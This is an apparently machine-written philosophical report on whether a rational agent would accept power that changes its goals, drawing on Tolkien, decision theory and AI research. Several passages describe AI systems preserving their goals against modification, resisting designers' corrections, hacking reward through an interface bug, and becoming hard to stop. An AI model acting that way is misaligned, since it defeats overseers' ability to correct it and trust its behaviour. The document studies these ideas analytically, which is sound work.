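# Whether a rational agent would accept power that will change its goals

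## The offer, and the terms needed to judge it

In J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–1955), the One Ring increases its bearer's power and gradually changes what the bearer wants. Several characters who could use it to win a war refuse it, citing the change in their own aims as a reason. Their refusal illustrates a general problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. The problem is whether a rational agent would accept power that it knows will alter its goals. Pills, public offices and machines that can rewrite their own programs raise the same question.

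The Ring offers real power in the novel. Gandalf, a wizard who leads the resistance to the tyrant Sauron, concedes in a passage from LitCharts' *The Two Towers* that "only the use of the Ring could give us surety of victory". In a speech that Marquette University hosts online, the elven ruler Galadriel reminds Frodo, the hobbit who carries the Ring, that "the rings give power according to the measure of each possessor". She tells him that before he could use that power, he would have to grow far stronger and train his will to dominate others. On her account, then, some of the change in the bearer comes before the power.

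*Let Folly Be Our Cloak* (2013), an essay on Tolkien and power from the blog A Pilgrim in Narnia, reprints the council's debate over whether to use the Ring. Boromir, a soldier from a country already at war with Sauron, asks why the council speaks only of hiding or destroying it. He argues that his people are brave but may still lose, and that the Ring could serve as their weapon. Elrond, the elf-lord who hosts the council, answers that only those who already have great power could wield the Ring at will, and that it is more dangerous for them. Any of them who used it to overthrow Sauron would "set himself on Sauron's throne" and become a new tyrant. He adds that even Sauron was not evil in the beginning. Elrond refuses to take the Ring to wield it, and so does the wizard Gandalf.

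Gandalf has by then already refused the Ring once, in private, when Frodo tried to give it to him. He says he does not wish "to become like the Dark Lord himself", and that the Ring would reach his heart through pity and "the desire of strength to do good" (quoted on the fan site Valar Guild). The Ring tempts him with something he already wants, but he fears that the desire will change. He tells Frodo that "neither strength nor good purpose will last" (quoted in the study guide SparkNotes). Tolkien went further in a draft letter. According to a summary on the reference site Tolkien Gateway, a Gandalf who mastered the Ring would have been far worse than Sauron, because he would have gone on ordering the world for its "good" until good itself seemed evil. This Gandalf would still call his aims good, which suggests that a bearer might not notice that his goals had changed.

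Elrond's answer to Boromir combines several reasons for not using the Ring. The Ring belongs to Sauron, who made it, and that would count against using it even if it left its bearer's aims intact. Elrond also thinks that merely desiring the Ring corrupts the heart, so the damage starts before anyone accepts it. The problem in decision theory leaves out both complications. It concerns a tool that works, that changes its user only after the user has accepted it, and whose effects the user foresees. The ring of Gyges in Plato's *Republic* poses a different test. It makes its wearer invisible, and so able to do wrong unpunished, but does not change the wearer's goals.

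### The problem stated

In this report, an *artefact* is any tool, substance or office that enlarges what its user can bring about and also changes the user's goals. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The *present self*, who decides whether to accept the artefact, has the utility function u0. If it refuses, it keeps u0 and chooses from a set of outcomes R. If it accepts, it can reach a larger set A that includes all of R, but the *later self*, who chooses from A, has a different utility function, u1. Unless something stops it, the later self will pick whichever outcome in A has the highest u1.

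The present self knows what A contains, what u1 is, and that the later self will act on u1. The artefact does not change the agent's ability to reason, so any difference in how the two selves would choose from the same outcomes comes from their goals.

The offer is puzzling because the agent wants the power now but will have different goals by the time it uses that power. Neither the power nor the change of goals would be puzzling alone. An agent that gained new options and kept u0 could ignore the ones it disliked, and a change of goals that brought no new power would give the present agent nothing in exchange.

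### Preference and utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing. Many economists treat a preference as only a pattern in what someone chooses, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. If preferences are patterns of choice, saying that the Ring changed its bearer's preferences only restates that the bearer now acts differently, whereas if they are judgements, it offers an explanation of why.

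Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and *transitive*, meaning that an agent who ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, also ranks C at least as high as A. If both assumptions hold and the list of options is finite, we can number the options so that a preferred option always has a higher number. These numbers record only the order of the options.

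To measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, turned to lotteries. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok, and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Offer this traveller either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the two seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The method values a lottery L at its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, weighted by their probabilities:

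EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

For the traveller this comes to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices among lotteries maximise the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Continuity* requires that if one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. *Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Continuity and independence both have critics, and sensible people violate independence in some well-known cases.

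The four conditions don't restrict what the agent wants. An agent can maximise expected utility while caring only about whether strangers go hungry, or only about ruling them. Gandalf's pity is part of his utility function, just as greed would be part of someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality because it leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The later self may therefore be as coherent as the present self, and anyone who wants to call u1 a corruption of u0 needs grounds from outside expected utility theory.

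### Changed goals and changed plans

People often form new preferences without changing what they ultimately want. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, describe someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets and then learns that the one on the left will win. The new preference for that ticket is *derived*, because it rests on a belief and a standing preference for winning. A *fundamental* preference rests on no other preference, and *goal change* means a change in fundamental preferences. Suppose a wizard with a ring of power starts commanding people because persuading them keeps failing. That is a change of plan, but it would be a goal change if he came to want obedience for its own sake.

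New information can also produce goal change, which makes goal change harder to distinguish from learning in practice. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses the taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The letter contains no evidence that company has become less enjoyable, so the news causes the change in the person's fundamental preferences without justifying it. An artefact that showed its user many new things might change the user's goals in the same way, and the user could mistake the change for having learned better.

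Some economists deny that fundamental preferences change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that heroin addicts want euphoria throughout, and take more of the drug because past use has made euphoria harder to produce. If every case were like that, there could be no artefacts in the sense used here, only tools that change what their users can get and how easily. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that building a model with stable preferences doesn't show that it should replace talk of changing preferences. That seems right, at least for anyone who thinks of preferences as states of mind.

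### Choices in sequence

Expected utility theory in its basic form covers a single choice. An agent who accepts the artefact will face two, one now and one later, with different goals at each. Decision theorists draw such cases as *decision trees*. Each point of choice is a node, and the agent's options there are branches, some of which lead to further nodes. Other nodes can represent chance events, with a probability on each branch.

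*Backward induction* is a way of analyzing a decision tree from its end. We start with the last choice and work out what the agent will choose there, given the preferences it will have by then. We then discard the other branches from that node and repeat the process one step earlier, until we reach the present.

A woman on her way home thinks of stopping at a bar for one drink. She seems to have three options: go straight home, have one drink and leave, or stay until closing time. If she is sure that after one drink she will want to stay, and will stay, then her choice is between going home and staying until closing time, however attractive a single drink may look. This method relies on her present preferences and a forecast of her later ones, so it is only as reliable as that forecast. Some philosophers also reject it as an account of how a rational agent plans, because they think an agent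 can settle on a plan and keep to it.

### Prediction, rationality and morality

In discussions of the Ring, it is easy to confuse what a bearer will do, what it would be rational to do, and what would be right, though the three can differ.

What an agent will do is a fact about that agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that typical people do not conform to expected utility theory, and that economists have built separate theories to describe how people actually choose. A proof that a rational agent would refuse the artefact would therefore be weak evidence that any particular person would refuse it.

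Rationality, on the minimal account, depends on the agent's own beliefs and goals, but moral rightness may not depend on those goals at all. Suppose a cruel agent is offered an artefact that would make it kind. Refusing might be entirely rational given its current beliefs and goals, but most people would still hope that it accepted.

Tolkien kept prediction and blame apart. At the end of the quest, Frodo stands at the one place where he can destroy the Ring, and he claims it for himself. In the Tolkien Estate's *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963*, Tolkien writes that the Ring's pressure at that moment was "impossible, I should have said, for any one to resist", which is a prediction about anybody in Frodo's position. He also makes a moral judgment of Frodo, writing that he does not regard what Frodo did as a moral failure. Neither remark bears directly on whether someone who could foresee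 that moment would have been rational to take the Ring in the first place.

### A worked example

Suppose a ruler wants to end a famine in the provinces next to her own. The modest aid she can send from her own stores will save some people but leave most of the famine as it is. Someone then offers her an artefact. She could use it to feed all the provinces and leave them free (relief), to feed them in return for a share in their government (compromise), or to take them by force (conquest). She knows that using it will make her care less about hunger and more about ruling.

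| Choice now | Outcome | Present self (u0) | Later self (u1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Modest aid | 10 | 0 |
| Accept | Relief | 100 | 20 |
| Accept | Compromise | 40 | 50 |
| Accept | Conquest | −50 | 70 |

The ruler could still send modest aid if she accepted the artefact, but both selves prefer both relief and compromise to modest aid, so it comes up only if she refuses the artefact. The example leaves out chance, so the ruler gets whichever outcome she chooses.

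The present self ranks relief first, then compromise, modest aid, and conquest. The later self ranks conquest first, then compromise, relief, and modest aid. Both would rather feed the provinces than leave most of them hungry, so the later ranking is not a complete reversal of the present one.

The sizes of the numbers also determine which lotteries each self considers as good as a certain outcome. The present self is indifferent between certain compromise and a lottery with a 60% chance of relief and a 40% chance of conquest, because 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40. The later self is indifferent between certain compromise and a lottery with a 60% chance of conquest and a 40% chance of relief, because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50.

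Within each column, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Doubling every number under u1 would describe the same later self, with the same preferences among all outcomes and lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for this reason, two people's utilities can't be compared without a further assumption, and the same applies to two selves with different goals. Saying that the present self's 100 for relief is more than the later self's 70 for conquest assumes that u0 and u1 share a scale. The table uses a shared scale for simplicity, but that assumption is questioned later, in the discussion of whose preferences should decide.

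## The argument that a rational agent refuses

On the numbers in the table, the ruler does better to refuse. If she accepts, her later self will conquer the provinces, which she now rates at −50, while refusing leaves her with modest aid, which she rates at 10. Her reasoning is an instance of *goal preservation*: an agent has reason to keep its present goals, because a later self that shares them will serve them better. Writers on artificial intelligence have worked the argument out in most detail, since a machine that could rewrite its own program might change its goals along with everything else. Applied to an artefact, the argument has five premises:

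1. The agent judges an act by its outcomes.
2. It judges those outcomes by the goals it has when it chooses.
3. It foresees how the artefact would change its goals.
4. A later self with the changed goals would serve the present goals worse than a later self that had kept them.
5. Nothing else in the offer makes up for that loss.

If all five hold, then by the agent's present standards accepting leads to a worse outcome than refusing, so an agent that maximises expected utility will refuse.

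The claim about the later self is the easiest to defend. A self that still has u0 will pick whatever u0 ranks highest, so a self with u1 can at best do equally well by u0. If the ruler had the artefact and kept her goals, she would choose relief, which is worth 100 to her now, but her later self will choose conquest. A milder change might leave her no worse off by u0, since a later self that enjoyed ruling more than she does but still put relief first would do exactly what she wants.

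The other premises are more open to dispute. People may misjudge how power will change them, some philosophers deny that present goals alone should determine the choice, and enough power might be worth some change of goals. For instance, if the ruler's later self preferred compromise to conquest, accepting would bring her 40 instead of 10.

### Gandhi and the pill

The usual illustration is a thought experiment about Mohandas Gandhi, the pacifist who led India's independence movement. In the Arbital article *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that he will murder people if he takes it. He does not want anyone murdered, so he refuses.

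After taking the pill, Gandhi would want to kill and would do so, perhaps contentedly and without ever regretting the pill. His later contentment is no reason to take it, because when he decides, he cares about whether people die, and feeling content later would not prevent their deaths.

Gandhi's refusal looks admirable, but the same reasoning would work equally well for a worthless goal. Arbital compares him to a machine that always does whatever it expects will produce the most paperclips. If its goal changed, it would make fewer paperclips, so by default it would also refuse the change. Anyone who finds the argument convincing for Gandhi must also accept it for the machine and for the cruel agent who turns down an artefact that would make it kind.

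Unlike the Ring, though, the pill gives Gandhi no power. He is already physically able to kill people, and the pill would not enable him to do anything else. Since he gains nothing, even a small loss by his present standards is enough to make him refuse. The example therefore doesn't test the premise about compensation. The people who refuse the Ring give up a chance of winning a war, and an argument that covers only the pill doesn't show that they are right to refuse.

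The blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* adds a payment to the example. Gandhi refuses the pill even for a million dollars, but accepts the same sum to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives. So an agent judging by the same goal can accept or refuse, depending on the size of the change and what comes with it.

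### From an informal argument to a proof

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form for machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. One of these drives leads almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from modification.

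In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro starts from the fact that a machine's changes to itself affect everything it does afterwards. A more efficient algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, but a mistake that subtly alters its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. It would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Omohundro concludes that an agent should maximise "your utility, not some other utility".

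This reasoning applies even when the new goal doesn't oppose the old one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), which gives a later version of the argument, describes a robot that wants only to win games of chess against good players. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers too, it would resist, because checkers would take time away from chess.

Omohundro expects machines to keep improving themselves, but to study their own workings and make their goals explicit so that they can gain power without changing what they want. This is sensible for a machine that can edit one part of itself and leave the rest alone, but an agent offered an artefact cannot take the power without the change in goals.

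The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the argument more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will*. He observes that an agent is more likely to act on its present final goals (another name for fundamental preferences) in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this convergent aim *goal-content integrity* and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy if something with the same goals will carry on. Similarly, Gandhi's death would only stop him from preventing murders, whereas the pill would lead him to commit them.

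Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its goals, but other reasons can outweigh it. Omohundro's drives are tendencies, which can also be overridden. Both writers allow exceptions, such as adopting a new goal to make a commitment credible, so neither proves that an agent will always refuse.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did prove a version. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers an agent that produces two things at every step: an action, and the policy that will choose its next action and next policy. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do after any given history of actions and observations. The value of a policy π after a history h is

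v(π, h) = u(h) + γv(π′, ha′)

where u(h) is the utility of the history so far, a′ is the action that π selects, π′ is the policy it selects to succeed it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. When the agent is waiting for an observation, it averages over the possible ones according to their probabilities. The same function u appears at every step, however much the policy has changed by then, so the formula builds in the premise that the agent judges the future by its present goals.

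Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that the policy π*, which always selects the most valuable combination of action and successor, will always select itself as its successor. To prove this, Hibbard supposes that after some history a different policy would be worth more than π*. That policy would still have to be worth more after at least one possible observation, so the action and successor it selects there would be worth more than those π* selects. This contradicts the definition of π*.

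The proof assumes that the discount γ stays constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. When a new policy is exactly as good as the old one, only the third assumption prevents the agent from switching.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Four years later, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when Omohundro's argument works and when it fails. Their agent also acts step by step. At each step it acts in the world and may also choose its utility function for the next step. It then receives a percept, the information the environment sends back. Every utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1.

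Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward, and its utility at each step is that reward. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then have the highest possible utility without winning another game.

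Whether the agent types the command depends on how it works out the value of its options, and Everitt and colleagues compare three methods. Let the present step be step 0, with the utility function u0. The functions at the following steps are u1, u2 and so on, and h0, h1 and h2 are the growing histories that they evaluate. The three values are then:

Hedonistic: E_ig[u1(h0) + γu2(h1) + γ²u3(h2) + …]

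Ignorant: E_ig[u0(h0) + γu0(h1) + γ²u0(h2) + …]

Realistic: E_re[u0(h0) + γu0(h1) + γ²u0(h2) + …]

Each E is an expected value. Under E_ig, the agent assumes that the policy it is evaluating will make all later choices, even if the agent changes its goals in the meantime. Under E_re, the agent predicts that each later self will act on the goals it has by then.

A *hedonistic* agent wants every later self to be satisfied by that later self's own standards. Theorem 14 states that always switching to the constant function is optimal for such an agent. The agent then collects a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. Once the chess agent has typed the command to switch, it no longer has a reason to play well. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it would care only about surviving to keep enjoying its utility, and might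 be hard to stop.

The theorem still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts what its later selves will do. The agent may type the command even though it knows it will never win another game, because it plans to judge that future by a standard that no longer includes winning.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks the effect of the command on its later choices. The chess agent would expect to keep making the same strong moves and winning the same games whether or not it types the command. Theorem 15 states that if two of its policies differ only in a single self-modification, it gives them exactly the same value, so it has no reason to type the command or to avoid it. If it does type the command, perhaps just to break a tie, its play may collapse, which it will not have foreseen.

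A *realistic* agent predicts what its later self will do and judges the result by its present utility function. In the chess example, it foresees that a self with the constant function would value every move equally and so would play worse. Fewer wins mean less utility under its present function, so it does not use the command. According to Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function.

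The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so even one bad reaction lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. Keeping the original policy would be worth more, so the agent rejects the successor. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

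Theorem 16 allows some self-modification. For example, an agent may rewrite its code to run faster if the new version behaves in essentially the same way. The guarantee also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. But it goes further than Hibbard's proposition because it holds however the agent breaks ties.

The same three methods give the ruler different answers. The artefact offers her one new utility function instead of letting her choose any function, but the calculation is otherwise similar.

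| Method | What she expects to choose after accepting | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Conquest, judged by u1 | 70 | 10 | Accept |
| Ignorant | Relief, judged by u0 | 100 | 10 | Accept |
| Realistic | Conquest, judged by u0 | −50 | 10 | Refuse |

The ignorant chess agent was indifferent, but the ignorant ruler is eager to accept, because the artefact also brings power and she assumes she will use it as she would today. Boromir reasons similarly when he argues for using the Ring as a weapon, assuming that whoever picks it up will keep using it for the aims they already had. The hedonistic ruler compares 70 under u1 with 10 under u0, which makes sense only if the two functions share a scale.

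A rational agent thus refuses only if it correctly forecasts its later self's choices and judges them by its present goals. Without a correct forecast, the ruler expects relief when her later self would choose conquest. If she forecasts correctly but judges by her later self's goals, she counts the conquest as a success.

### How much the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they define good performance as a high expected value of the original utility function, given what the agent will really do, and the realistic method tells the agent to maximise that quantity. Theorem 16 shows that the agent's later policies stay optimal too, but the two failures are more informative. They show that an agent can maximise something that looks like expected utility and still give up its goals. They don't show that a hedonistic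 agent is irrational, however. Everitt and colleagues count its behaviour as a failure because they measure success by the original goals, and a defender of the hedonistic method would question that measure.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a philosophical objection at the same point in the argument. It denies that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals in order to achieve them, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. The objection has some force if rationality requires only that an agent take the means to its goals while it has them, but expected utility theory requires more. The ruler still has u0 when she decides, and accepting is one of the acts she must evaluate by it. Since she expects accepting to end in conquest, it is a mistake at the time she accepts, whatever she wants afterwards.

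The theorems also have little bearing on artefacts as such. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent can combine any action in the world with any utility function for the next step, and the environment responds in the same way whichever function the agent picks. The agent could therefore keep its old goals, take the same actions and gain just as much as it would with new ones. Hibbard's agent has the same freedom, but the ruler can't accept the power without the change to her goals. So the theorems leave out what makes her decision difficult and, like the pill, do not test the premise about compensation.

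The arguments for refusal also assume flawless reasoning. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that sometimes choose the wrong action, have an inaccurate model of the environment, discount the future at the wrong rate, or start with goals slightly different from human values. It shows that the option to self-modify, which is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, can make the performance of these agents deteriorate exponentially. An agent that began with the right goals may gradually lose them. Arbital makes the related point that an agent may want to keep its preferences stable but lack the skill to modify itself safely.

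An agent that preserves its goals doesn't guarantee a good result for anyone else. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The chess agent's actual goal is reward, which its designer meant as a stand-in for winning. The agent might protect that goal and still tamper with the chess program to get reward without winning.

### Agents that care about more than outcomes

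So far the agent has cared only about the results of its choice. Many people also care about what kind of person they are and what they themselves do. When Gandalf tells Frodo that he does not wish to become like the Dark Lord, he seems to dread the change itself as well as the harm it would cause.

Suppose a safeguard ensured that the ruler's later self could choose only compromise. If she considered only the effect on the provinces, she would accept the power, since she values compromise at 40 and modest aid at only 10. But she might also see becoming someone who cares less about hunger as a loss in itself. If that loss outweighs the gain of 30, she will refuse, even though the provinces would have been better off had she accepted.

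Concern for character can also favour accepting. Bostrom notes that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. A cold person with that goal has a reason to take an artefact that will make them kind, even if they expect to do little good with it. Such people value having certain goals, whether or not they have those goals now. An agent that instead valued staying the same would have a reason to refuse every artefact, including one that improved it by its own standards.

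These concerns fit into expected utility theory if we describe the outcomes more fully, so that the ruler chooses between "modest aid, and I still care about hunger" and "compromise, and I care less". They do not fit into the model that Everitt and colleagues use, where utility functions can take account of how an agent acts in the world but not of which utility function it has. They considered having agents penalise changes to themselves, but decided that this was unnecessary and might block useful changes too. Their realistic agent protects its goals only for the sake of what those goals will bring about.

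Concern about one's own actions is more complicated, because the right choice depends on exactly what the agent objects to. In a forum post, the LessWrong user erratio imagines that Gandhi is the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete an AI hostile to humanity. The pill would give him something like power, since it would make him willing to kill. If Gandhi wants as few people as possible to die, he may have to take it, provided that he expects to kill fewer people than he saves. If he wants never to be a murderer, he has a strong reason to refuse, however many deaths the murder would prevent. Other commitments favour accepting. If a ruler had promised her people to use every means of ending the famine, that promise would give her some reason to take the artefact, however well or badly it turned out.

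Besides not wanting murder to happen, Gandhi might believe it is wrong. A defence of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on LessWrong grants that an agent who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who will do it. It adds that a general argument for goal preservation can't rely on such beliefs, because the argument is supposed to apply whether or not there are moral facts. It is also meant to cover the paperclip machine, which has no view about right and wrong.

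Finally, someone may treat "do not murder" as a rule about the choice in front of them. A single fixed utility function has trouble representing such a rule. If the function counts each of Gandhi's murders as equally bad, maximizing it would require him to commit one today to avoid committing two next year, which the rule forbids. Swallowing a pill is not murder, so the rule gives him no reason to refuse it, even if he is certain that the pill will make him stop following the rule.

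## The later self as an opponent

When the ruler refuses the artefact because she foresees a conquest, she treats her later self much like a neighbouring ruler, whose choice she can predict but not make. Economists have studied people in this position since the 1950s, mostly in cases with smaller stakes, such as plans to save money or not to smoke.

### One person as a series of players

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period. At any moment τ, the consumer ranks plans by

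Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the satisfaction it gives at that time, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t lies from the present. The consumer picks the best plan and starts on it, but remains free to reconsider. Strotz asked whether this consumer would keep to the plan if everything turned out as expected.

A later self usually won't want to follow the earlier self's plan, because each gives extra weight to its own present. Suppose a day's smoking gives a smoker 4 units of pleasure but causes a loss of 6 units of health years later, and the smoker gives half weight to anything beyond today. Seen from today, smoking tomorrow is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the smoker plans to stop tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, smoking is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so the smoker carries on, despite having learned nothing new and made no wrong forecast.

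Strotz proved that a consumer will reliably confirm earlier plans only if the weight on future utility shrinks by the same proportion with each unit of delay, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957. He called this the harmony case, and supposed that most people are born with weights that follow a different pattern and have to learn to plan consistently.

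Strotz described the consumer outside the harmony case as being in an "intertemporal tussle", and a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared the situation to a family of brothers in which the eldest always divides the yearly income of an estate, knowing that he will die next and that his successor will have other favourites. Strotz did not think such a tussle was irrational, but he thought a rational person would take it into account. That person could bind the later self in advance, or choose the best plan among those the later self will actually follow, which Strotz called *consistent planning*.

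Strotz's successive selves share the utility function u and disagree only about timing, whereas an artefact changes u itself. His theorem about the harmony case therefore doesn't guarantee that the ruler will keep to her plan, since she could weigh all dates consistently and still turn to conquest. But his description of the problem does apply to her, because a later self who ranks outcomes differently will carry out or abandon her plan.

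In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling extended the idea well beyond timing. His main example is Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*, who begs his crew not to let the blacksmith cauterise the stump of his leg, although he knows what will happen if the wound is left untreated. Schelling says that people act "as if" two selves were alternately in command, but declines to say whether there really are two.

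A later self is an opponent when the present self tries to frustrate its preferences, not whenever preferences change. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer wants his winter preferences to govern the choice, even though summer and winter activities compete for the same budget. But someone who asks for a hotel room without a television because he expects to want the late movie is trying to frustrate the person he will be that evening. Schelling suggests that in the holiday case it is as if a manager stood above the passing moods and treated them evenhandedly. In the hotel case there is no manager, and he concludes that we should analyse the choices as moves in a strategic game. In the ruler's game, she first chooses whether to accept the power, and if she does, her later self makes the second move.

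### Naive and sophisticated choice

A *naive* chooser assumes that it can follow any path through the decision tree and starts along the one that now looks best. A *sophisticated* chooser uses backward induction to work out which paths it would actually follow, and picks the best of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. Their song will make him want to stay with them for good. His first choice is to hear it unbound and then sail home, his second is to sail home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, and his last is to stay on the island. A naive Ulysses sails unbound and never gets home, while a sophisticated Ulysses foresees that he would stay and has himself tied up.

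The offer to the ruler, as it stands, includes no mast.

| Way of choosing | Her plan | Value she expects (u0) | What happens | Value she gets (u0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accept, then send relief | 100 | Conquest | −50 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | 10 | Modest aid | 10 |

The naive ruler ends up 60 worse off than if she had refused. She resembles the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues described, but her mistake doesn't require ignorance. She may know that she will come to care more about ruling and still plan as if today's decision to send relief settled what she will do when she has the artefact.

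The sophisticated ruler avoids the disaster but gives up a great deal. The same encyclopedia reports the complaint that a bound Ulysses is rational when he chooses but not over the whole voyage, because sailing past unbound was better and only his own later choice ruled it out. The same complaint applies to the ruler, since only her later self prevents relief. Defenders of resolute choice reply that an agent can sometimes carry out the original plan anyway, though the encyclopedia favors sophistication.

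### When "opponent" is the right word

Suppose the artefact exactly reversed the ruler's preferences. Her later self would then rate conquest at 50, modest aid at −10, compromise at −40 and relief at −100. The better an outcome was for one self, the worse it would be for the other, so the later self would literally be an opponent. Omohundro's example of a book lover who acquires the goal of burning books comes close to this.

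If the artefact instead made the ruler care only about music, her later self would not be opposed to her aims for the provinces. It might neglect the provinces, use the artefact to pay for an orchestra, or feed the provinces because somebody asked. The ruler would have reason to worry that this self would be careless with the provinces, but not that it would set out to harm them.

The later self in the worked example still shares some of her goals, since both selves rank relief and compromise above modest aid. The later self wants the provinces fed, but it cares more about owning them.

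These differences matter less for the decision itself, because the ruler only needs to know which outcome her later self will put first. The exact opposite and the partly sympathetic self would both choose conquest, which would leave her with −50. Even a thoroughly hostile self could be harmless if modest aid were the worst option the artefact gave it. However, the goals that the partly sympathetic self shares with her do make a deal possible.

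### A dilemma that costs both selves

If the ruler refuses the artefact, she gets modest aid, worth 10 under u0 and 0 under u1. Compromise would be worth 40 under u0 and 50 under u1. But she can't count on compromise, because once her later self has the artefact, it can get 70 from conquest.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Johanna Thoma, 2017) discusses a similar case from David Hume. Two farmers would each gain from the other's help at harvest, but one field ripens first. Once its owner has harvested his crop, he has no reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone, though both would have preferred to help each other. The ruler is in the neighbour's position. Her case differs in that if she refuses, the later self never exists, so it can't be dissatisfied with its payoff of 0.

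That oddity disappears if she has already accepted the power and can still act before her goals change. The two selves can then be in a full Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts this way than if both do. Suppose the ruler can use her last hour to order her officials to give the food away freely, and her later self can either hold back or send in the army. If neither acts against the other, the result is compromise. If both do, suppose relief and conquest are equally likely. That gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25 to the present self and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 to the later one.

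| | Later self holds back | Later self sends the army |
|---|---|---|
| Present self gives no order | Compromise (40, 50) | Conquest (−50, 70) |
| Present self gives the order | Relief (100, 20) | Even chance of relief or conquest (25, 45) |

In each bracket, the present self's utility comes first. The ruler does better by giving the order, whether her later self holds back (100 instead of 40) or sends the army (25 instead of −50). The later self does better by sending the army, whether there is no order (70 instead of 50) or one to overturn (45 instead of 20). So they get 25 and 45, although they would get 40 and 50 if both held back. This result doesn't depend on a shared scale, because we never compare one self's utilities with the other's. With these utilities, the ruler should accept the artefact, since even the fight gives her more than the 10 she gets by refusing.

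An agreement would help both selves, but it is hard to see how they could make one. Schelling points out that selves who are never present at the same time and have no mediator can hardly negotiate. He imagines each self appointing an attorney to reach and enforce a bargain. The ruler's later self could not appoint anyone until it existed, and by then it would already hold the power the bargain was meant to limit.

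Thoma doubts that a later self would have reason to honour such a bargain anyway. If the two selves are separate agents, the later one never promised anything. It is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked, and who may see no reason to repay the favour. If they are stages of a single agent, she made the promise to herself, has since changed her mind, and no longer wants it kept. Thoma can't see how the two stages could be close enough for the promise to count as the later one's, yet distinct enough for the earlier one's preferences to still matter.

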